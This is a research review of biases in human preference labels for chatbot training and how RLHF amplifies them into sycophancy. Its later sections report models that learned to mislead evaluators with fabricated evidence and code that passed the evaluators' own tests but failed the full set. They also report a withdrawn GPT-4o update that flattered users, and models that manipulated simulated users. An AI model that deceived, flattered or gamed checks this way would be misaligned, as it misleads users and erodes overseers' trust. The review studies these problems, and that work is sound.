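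*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) found that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how a person expresses confidence. Online participants chose a partner for a task with money at stake. Some read statements from two candidates, one who claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and one who expected to be below average. Others watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one had an expansive posture and a confident voice while the other looked down and spoke timidly. Participants chose again after learning that both candidates had done badly.

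| How the candidates showed confidence | Participants | Chose the confident one at first | Chose the confident one after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 222 | 68% | 40% |
| Posture and voice | 222 | 69% | 67% |
| Written statement, repeat experiment | 105 | 59% | 36% |
| Posture and voice, repeat experiment | 96 | 69% | 66% |

Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by plausible deniability. A written claim can turn out to be false, but a loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to any specific claim. In a later experiment, this deniability no longer protected candidates whose manner clearly referred to performance on the task.

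An authoritative style might protect a chatbot much as confident posture protects a person. A polished, well-organised reply can convey as much assurance as one that says "I am certain", without an explicit claim that the reader can hold against it later. This is an extrapolation, and any such protection is limited, because a rater who discovers a false statement can still penalise the reply.

Noticing calibration also takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six. Both used confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults used calibration, and they were less able to do this while performing a second task. Raters hurrying through several criteria may therefore fail to use evidence of overconfidence.

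### Doubt in words and doubt in numbers

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants and found that people do not dislike every admission of doubt, although the confidence heuristic seems to imply that they do. Participants rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but did not mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or said that one event was "more likely" than another. When participants chose directly between advisers, most favoured advice that included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, people disliked it when otherwise confident advisers added the word "probably".

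Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between an adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one study, participants chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied news-style texts about unemployment, migration, tigers and global temperature. In four experiments with 4,249 people, some participants saw only a number, some also saw a numerical range, and some read a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with the number alone.

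| Outcome | Numerical range | Sentence admitting doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The sentence made the number seem about twice as uncertain as the range did but reduced trust nearly four times as much. Some loss of trust is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge, because a reader who had not thought about error learns that the figure is inexact. The extra loss probably comes from vagueness, since readers of "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess how wrong the number might be, which they could see from a range.

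Single words such as "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, because readers didn't take them as a sign of uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose participants relied on "I think it's" about half as often as on a plain statement. One difference is that "I think" refers to the speaker's knowledge, while "around" describes the number. People also expect an unemployment figure to be approximate, but not the name of a capital city.

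In a field test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "estimated" and a range to the headline figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians. Individual readers can still react differently to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

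*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested whether admitting doubt about a forecast lowers trust less than admitting doubt about a current figure. The study used estimates of current COVID-19 deaths and forecasts for the coming week, with 2,309 participants in Britain. A sentence admitting doubt lowered trust in the number, with no significant difference between current figures and forecasts. A range did not significantly lower trust in either case.

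The results matter for preference data because chatbots usually express doubt in the form that reduces trust the most. Many of the hedges that Zhou and colleagues collected are close to "I'm not sure", and few answers in the main datasets state a numerical confidence.

### Flattery and agreement

Research on flattery mostly concerns compliments, which are not quite the same as agreeing with someone's opinion. Vonk (2002) and others found that people want to believe good things about themselves, so they tend to like those who flatter them. Observers are more inclined to doubt the flatterer's sincerity.

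Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) tested whether flattery works on people who can see through it. In one study, 55 students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store blatantly flattered them. The researchers measured the students' immediate and considered reactions to the store, then asked again three days later. Students discounted the praise when they thought about it, but HKUST (2010) reports that the flattery could still have a positive effect. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the immediate reactions also had more influence than the considered ones.

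The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger in students who had engaged in self-criticism and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. If this carries over to chatbots, users who ask for advice when they feel bad about their own conduct would be the most susceptible. However, the sample was small, and liking a shop is very different from judging that an answer is good.

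A rater who compares two replies makes a considered judgment, so obvious praise may lose much of its effect on the label even if it still makes people want to return to the chatbot. Praise may still have some effect on the label, since affirmation also raised considered ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

Flattery research also suggests that results may differ when raters judge replies to other people's prompts. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that onlookers may think well of an apparently sincere compliment on reflection, but also spontaneously compare themselves with the person who received it, which makes their reaction less favorable. WebGPT's raters were onlookers in this sense, but in most of the other datasets people judged replies to their own prompts. None of the label studies has compared agreement bias between the two situations using the same answers.

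Prior opinions affect trust in information too. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave people a figure showing that migration from the EU was still adding to Britain's population. People with positive attitudes to immigration trusted the number and its source more than those with negative attitudes, but both groups reacted to uncertainty in the same way. The researchers also cite work in which people's views on climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted ambiguous numerical ranges. So a rater may prefer a claim that fits their views because they find it more believable, without wanting to be flattered, and the preference label would be the same in either case.

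### Evidence from different countries

The broadest international evidence on how expressing doubt affects trust comes from Kerr and colleagues, who told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. The countries included China, Japan, South Korea and Mexico, as well as eight in Europe, North America and Australia. Admitting doubt in a sentence reduced trust in the number by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and giving a range reduced it by 0.15.

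Countries differed in how much they initially trusted the number, but the effect of either message varied little between them, except in South Korea, where the range reduced trust more than elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues considered whether a cultural discomfort with uncertainty might explain this, but Japan and France also score high on that measure and did not react the same way. Kerr and colleagues did not design the study to compare cultures, and 12 countries are too few to test such explanations.

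This is fairly good evidence that the penalty for vague doubt extends beyond Western countries, but it covers one topic in the first months of a pandemic. The participants came from online survey panels, and none of the countries is in Africa or South Asia.

The other effects have much narrower support. The experiments on overconfident advisers used mainly American students and online workers, and the classic studies of persuasion and fluency also relied on students. Chan and Sengupta's experiment suggests that flattery works in Hong Kong, but a single experiment there cannot show whether it works equally well elsewhere. The evidence does not establish that these heuristics are universal, although there is little sign of a culture in which they reverse.

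### What this predicts for preference labels

A typical rater has a few minutes, often cannot check the facts and rarely learns which answer was right. Confident advisers did best under similar conditions. The next table converts each effect size $d$ into a win rate so that it can be compared with preference labels, using the same formula as for affirming chatbots earlier, $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

| Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations | Implied win rate |
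|---|---|---|
| Confident over cautious adviser, no feedback (Sah and colleagues, credibility) | 0.49 | 64% |
| Number alone over number with a sentence of doubt (van der Bles and colleagues) | 0.55 | 65% |
| The same comparison in 12 countries (Kerr and colleagues) | 0.19 | 55% |
| Number alone over number with a range (van der Bles and colleagues) | 0.15 | 54% |
| Clearly visible over less visible statement (Reber and Schwarz) | 0.13 | 54% |

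By the same rough conversion, effects of this size would be enough to produce the 53% to 60% win rates that recur in the preference datasets, so ordinary raters could have produced these labels.

Preference data could also test predictions drawn from the research on doubt. Raters should penalise "I'm not sure" more than a stated range or probability. If raters learn the correct answer after each judgment, that penalty should shrink, and they should start to penalise confident errors more than hesitant ones. The effect of emphasis is harder to predict, since Price and Stone's students preferred extreme probabilities while Gaertig and Simmons found no general preference for certainty. The labels, which showed no reward for strengtheners, are closer to Gaertig and Simmons's finding.

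This would work only if the feedback concerned the truth. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to agree with the researchers. Such training can correct careless or idiosyncratic judgments, but if the researchers also trust confident answers they haven't checked, the raters will learn to do the same.

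## Differences between countries, kinds of rater and individuals

If a bias is part of human judgment, it should point the same way in every country and every kind of rater, and individuals should differ little in how strongly they have it. Totals for a whole dataset can't show whether raters differ. If raters choose the longer answer in 58% of pairs overall, every rater may choose it 58% of the time, or 70% of raters may choose it 70% of the time while the other 30% prefer the shorter answer and choose the longer one only 30% of the time. Researchers need many labels from each rater to tell these cases apart.

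### Individual raters in Community Alignment

Community Alignment records who gave each label. Movva and colleagues used this to estimate how much raters differ on the features that their seven-dataset analysis had found there. They let the effect of a feature vary from person to person:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)}}, \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

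Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is the effect of feature $j$ on rater $a$, $\beta_j$ is the average effect and $\tau_j$ is the spread between raters. Under this model, the share of raters whose effect has the opposite sign to the average is $\Phi(-|\beta_j|/\tau_j)$. The last column of the table uses this formula, except for the 18%, which is the researchers' own estimate.

| Feature of the answer | Average effect | Spread between raters | Raters who lean the other way |
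|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Concrete suggestions without ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

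The preference for lists over prose was among the strongest in the dataset, and raters disagreed about it by far the most. Between otherwise equal answers, an average rater would choose the one with one standard deviation more prose about 41% of the time. A rater one standard deviation more averse to prose than average would choose it 31% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation less averse would choose it 51% of the time, which is roughly indifference. The preference for concrete suggestions was much closer to universal, but few people would call it a bias.

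The differences between raters seem to be real. When Movva and colleagues split the raters in half, largely the same features were divisive in both halves (a correlation of 0.77). Learning one person's taste for lists from up to 16 conversations also improved predictions of that person's other choices, though only by about 1%.

This analysis provides little evidence about length, agreement or confidence. It assumes that length affects every rater equally, so it can't estimate how much the effect varies between raters. None of the dataset's features concerns admitting ignorance. The feature closest to affirmation is the focus on emotions and empathy. The 40% for that feature is less dramatic than it looks, because almost every rater was close to indifferent.

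### How much people disagree about length

The evidence that people differ on length is less direct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed by more than a slight preference on 39% of pairs from MultiPref, whose raters came from Prolific, and 24% of pairs from HelpSteer2, whose raters came from Scale AI. The researchers then read a sample from each dataset and judged what had caused the disagreement, sometimes naming several causes.

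| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

Verbosity was the most common cause in both columns. The samples were small, so the differences between the columns may be noise. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

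This fits Caoui's estimate that, for an average prompt, a quarter to a third of Chatbot Arena's voters would prefer the shorter answer. It doesn't show that these preferences are stable personal tastes, since the same rater may want a detailed answer about necklaces and a short one about hotpot.

Published labels can also understate the disagreement between raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. This removes careless work, but also judgments from people with unusual tastes.

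In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) claim more dramatic differences between individuals. They ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after each vote, and only 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model.

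I would expect sparse data to produce much of that gap.

These users averaged 59 prompts across about 20 chatbots, so each user saw each chatbot only about six times. The Bradley-Terry model can give an extreme score to a chatbot that won or lost all of its few contests, while Elo changes a score only a little after each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would help show which explanation is right.

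### Countries, politics and populations

Movva and colleagues also tested whether preferences in Community Alignment differed between demographic groups. Preferences differed by country on letter templates and outlines, traditional and cautious choices, gradual preparation, sustainability and technology. Political groups differed most clearly on cultural or spiritual reflections, but also on sustainability, technology, community and food. Raters were divided over lists, and their preference for them varied with age, education and gender, but not detectably with country or politics.

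The published results give only p-values, so they don't show which country or party preferred what, or by how much. The test also treats each label as independent, although many come from the same person. A few prolific raters with strong tastes could therefore create an apparent national difference. Most of the features that varied with country or politics concern content, where one would expect culture to matter.

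PRISM found that chatbot rankings differed by participants' location. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States. Some of this may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants were also unstable. Some may come from the prompts, since the groups tended to raise different subjects and the rankings changed with the subject. But people's preferences also differed when they asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

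In a regression on PRISM's scores, longer replies scored somewhat higher, despite the 50-word limit. So did replies with numbered points or a closing question. All the features in the regression, including others such as refusals, together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The regression pooled all the countries, so it can't show whether the preference for length holds in each country.

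The best international evidence on expressions of doubt is still the experiment by Kerr and colleagues, in which a sentence admitting uncertainty reduced trust by similar amounts in 12 countries. In Community Alignment, American raters had nearly the same weak preference for agreement as other raters when the user's factual claim was valid. There seems to be no comparable test of raters' preference for length.

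*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences in Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* compares populations by fitting the same regression separately to two sets of Arena votes and to MultiPref, with roughly 1,000 to 1,500 pairs in each. The regression covers nine style features and uses only pairs whose answers had similar meanings. One feature, "richness", counts nouns, adjectives and conjunctions, so it roughly measures length. More richness raised the odds of winning by 68% and 89% in the two Arena sets, but by about 20% in MultiPref, where the effect was not statistically significant.

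*Feedback Forensics* found at least as strong a preference for verbose answers in MultiPref as in Arena votes, so that result may not reflect a difference between voters and hired raters. Restricting the comparison to similar answers may have removed much of the extra content that MultiPref's raters valued. The regression also found that authoritative wording slightly hurt an answer in MultiPref and made almost no difference in the Arena sets. None of the three populations rewarded it, which agrees with the earlier evidence on strengtheners. A follow-up experiment with only ten participants linked such preferences to personality.

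### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref allows a better comparison because experts and crowdworkers judged the same answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where neither group's verdict needed a tie-breaking rule. On MT-Bench, another collection with both kinds of rater, the figure was 8.5%.

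Random error alone could produce reversals at this rate. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical tastes, and each rater independently picks the better answer with probability $p$. Among pairs where both members of each group agree with each other, the groups will choose opposite winners at a rate of

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right)^2}$$

If any two raters agree 70% of the time, slightly below the rate in OpenAI's older projects, then $p$ is about 0.82 and the formula gives 9.2%. The match is partly luck, and the calculation assumes that the 2,885 pairs are those on which each group was unanimous. Still, the reversals are not much evidence that expertise changes what people prefer.

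Both groups also ranked the chatbots in the same order. *Whose Gold?* warns that the rankings would probably differ on a leaderboard with more chatbots, because the choice of group changed the chatbots' win rates. Three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Studies that use such judges in place of people may therefore underrepresent expert opinion.

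*Style Over Substance* (2023) provides better evidence about length and accuracy because it deliberately varied both in the answers it tested. When judging helpfulness, experts preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did, so hiring experts would not necessarily reduce length bias. Perhaps experts found the extra detail more useful.

Experts were much better at noticing false statements. Crowdworkers' accuracy judgments gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955, which implies that crowdworkers would judge the correct answer more accurate about 51% of the time. Expertise should therefore matter most for confidence bias. But neither comparison varied how confident the answers sounded, and there is no good estimate of how much less a confident tone sways experts.

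### Two vendors on the same answers

The most direct way to test whether changing vendors removes these biases would be to have two vendors label the same answers under the same instructions. No public study appears to have done this for preferences between chatbot answers, and the closest studies each lack something important.

| Study | Groups compared | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) | 96 raters from two platforms | Safety of 990 chatbot conversations |
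| *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) | Two vendors, experts and language models | Uses of products mentioned in reviews |
| *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) | Laboratory participants, Prolific and Mechanical Turk workers | Gestures of animated characters |

In the study of gestures, all three groups had similar preferences. Its Mechanical Turk workers were also attentive, whereas over 75% of those in an earlier study did not finish, often because they failed attention checks. The researchers suspect that better pay explains the difference. So two projects that hire from the same platform can get work of very different quality, and a fair comparison of vendors would need to keep pay equal.

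Such a comparison could be small. If each vendor labelled about 1,500 pairs, with many raters contributing a few labels each, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in how often raters chose the longer answer. A developer that already buys labels from two vendors could send both the same batch. Some may have done so privately.

### Raters who contradict themselves

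A rater's label may not reflect a stable opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person rated nearly identical material twice. In the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such cases (20%). One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. However, PRISM's raters scored several replies at once, so a reply might have received a lower score because it appeared beside better ones.

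In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 36% of cases, but many of those cases compare prompts that differ in harm. For prompts that meant the same thing, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

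Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their errors did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, since a rater who gives every prompt 100 is both perfectly consistent and very strict. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor could not easily avoid it by recruiting different people.

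These results concern harm, and nobody seems to have run the same test on length, agreement or confidence. If raters' lapses are random, they make an existing bias look smaller and don't create a new one. For example, if raters who normally choose the longer answer 60% of the time pick at random in a fifth of comparisons, the observed rate falls to 58%. But tired raters might instead choose by length or tone, and their lapses would then add to the bias.

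Raters may not notice that a recorded label is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters swapped raters' stated preferences, and the raters did not detect the change. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures, so a developer might not notice either. The result also suggests caution about raters' written explanations, which may describe a choice they never made.

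Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's temporary state could shift labels in a consistent direction. They suggest that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a reply by $\delta$, the average label shifts by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the shift is three percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it.

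Those numbers are illustrations, and the paper has no data. Most of the evidence it cites on strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference ranking. Its planned pilot would measure validating language in the output of three versions of a Tülu 3 model. That could test the measuring method, but not whether raters' states had any effect. Testing the idea itself would require either a controlled experiment or records of what each rater had read before each judgment, which companies generally keep private.

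## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

In most of the datasets, raters chose the longer or more agreeable answer in 53% to 60% of comparisons. A chatbot trained on labels with this mild preference can end up favouring length or agreement in most of its answers. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely rather than reproducing the rate at which raters chose each kind, so training repeatedly reinforces a small advantage in score.

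### When a behaviour grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions for this. They suppose that training finds the best possible solution to the usual RLHF objective, including its charge for straying from the starting model. The trained chatbot then gives answer $r$ to prompt $p$ with probability

$$\pi_k(r \mid p) = \frac{\pi_0(r \mid p)\, e^{k\,s(p,r)}}{Z}$$

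where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $s$ is the reward model's score and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation strength $k$ is 1 divided by the price of straying, so a lower price means stronger optimisation.

Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr_k(g=1) - \Pr_0(g=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{k s}\right)}{Z}$$

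The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight $e^{ks}$ among the starting model's own answers, meaning that answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than answers that don't. If the starting model always or never shows it, the covariance is zero and training doesn't change how often it appears. The theorem applies to length and hedging as well as agreement.

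Rater bias affects training through the reward model's scores. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited labels, this gap equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. When the average is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement.

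Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for reward models that fit the raters' choices imperfectly, but it is of little use for biases this small. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer about 55% of the time and all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. The theorem guarantees a gap only if the reward model's predicted probabilities are within about 1.8 percentage points of the true ones on average. A gap can still exist when the errors are larger.

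### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief, which the starting model endorses 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so the reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. To keep things simple, assume that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. Then

$$\frac{\Pr_k(\text{agree})}{\Pr_k(\text{correct})} = \frac{0.30}{0.70}\times e^{0.20k}$$

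Agreement rises to about 34% at strength 1 and about 76% at strength 10. Strength 10 is not extreme on paper, since OpenAI's main summarisation runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, which corresponds to strength 20. The formula gives 96% agreement at that strength, although real training doesn't reach the ideal solution.

The result is the same if scores vary within each group instead of being constant, as long as they vary in the same way in both groups and the averages are 0.20 apart. It changes if one group has more of the very high scores, or if the reward also depends on accuracy.

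Suppose the 55% describes a choice between equally accurate answers, and that accuracy alone would win 60% of comparisons. Accuracy then adds about 0.41 to the score of every answer that corrects the false belief. The gap becomes −0.20, so training makes agreement rarer even though raters are still biased toward it. Accuracy only has to add as much to the score as agreement does to stop agreement from becoming more common, but raters who can't tell which answer is right give no credit for accuracy.

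A few high-scoring corrections can have the same effect. In the last column of the table, one correction in 20 scores 1 and the rest score 0, while agreeing answers still score 0.20.

| Optimisation strength | Agreement, constant scores | Agreement, accuracy adds 0.41 to corrections | Agreement, one correction in 20 scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% | 33% |
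| 5 | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% | 0.3% |

The last column rises and then collapses because strong optimisation depends mostly on the highest scores. A few unusually persuasive agreeing answers would push the result up instead.

Winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average score either. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.09 lower than the correction's. The lower average hardly matters in this example, because training soon makes the bad answers rare and agreement still grows at any training strength above about 0.1.

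Keeping the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, as WebGPT did, uses only the ranking of the scores. If all answers that agree with the user received one score and all corrections a slightly lower one, that tiny gap would have the same effect as a large one. With 30% of sampled answers agreeing, the best of four would agree $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time, since it would be a correction only if all four were. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually smaller.

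The same arithmetic applies to hedging. In the older datasets, raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. If a starting model hedged in 20% of its answers, training at strength 10 with a bias of that size would reduce the share to 7%.

### How often reward models favour the false belief

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were mostly factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first.

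The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. That is common enough to matter, though the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of a growing number of answers, agreement increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

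The instructions may have changed more than how much the answers agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the supportive answers could also have sounded more encouraging or less hedged, and they did not control for length. Some prompts are also poor tests of accuracy, such as one where the user guesses that the chatbot's favourite colour is blue.

Reward models can also exaggerate raters' preferences, as they did with length, so the gap may be larger than the labels imply.

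Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement bias is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a false belief will favour answers that repeat it. They did not test this. Community Alignment is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture, since its raters judged replies to their own prompts and barely favoured agreement.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

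*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. Thirty-five people from Upwork with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they were right.

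| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

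Correctness barely changed after training. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained one sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

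The reading result has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither it nor the model answering the questions could identify the right answer, so training could improve only the argument.

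Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other reading experiment.

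*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. This is a reasonable point about raters, who often can't check an answer. But real chatbots normally see the text they are asked about, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary training would mislead people.

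Together, the original and the repeat resemble the first two columns of the worked example. When the reward can't detect accuracy, training improves whatever else it rewards. When the reward can detect accuracy and the model can learn it, training can favor accuracy instead. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problems were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The programming reward came from two simple tests chosen to resemble the evaluators' habits, so the result shows what an incomplete check can do in training but is not evidence that human labels were biased.

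### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

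This account fits the theory well. Suppose the main reward scores agreement 0.3 points below correction and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. With these invented numbers, agreement would begin to grow once the thumbs signal had more than 37.5% of the weight, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

The episode is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because the update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also came from ordinary users judging their own conversations, so the episode provides little evidence about paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained to win simulated users' approval learned manipulative ways of getting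 it, which suggests that user feedback carries a particular risk.

OpenAI's checks before release, like the reward, failed to account for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response.

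### Sycophancy without biased raters

Several other parts of training can also make a model sycophantic. The three open models that Yang and colleagues studied were already sycophantic before preference training. In one of them, OLMo 3, agreement with users' stated opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training and by 11.7 in the next stage. Raters' preference for agreement had no direct influence on that later stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

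*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model, meaning a model trained only to continue text, deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every version with later training. Yang and colleagues, however, found that base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. Base models are not built to hold a conversation, so results on them may depend heavily on how researchers prompt them and score their replies.

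Preference training can teach this behaviour even from pairs that no human has labelled and that don't contain it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer after an objection. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For about half of the pairs, the developers had labelled a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's.

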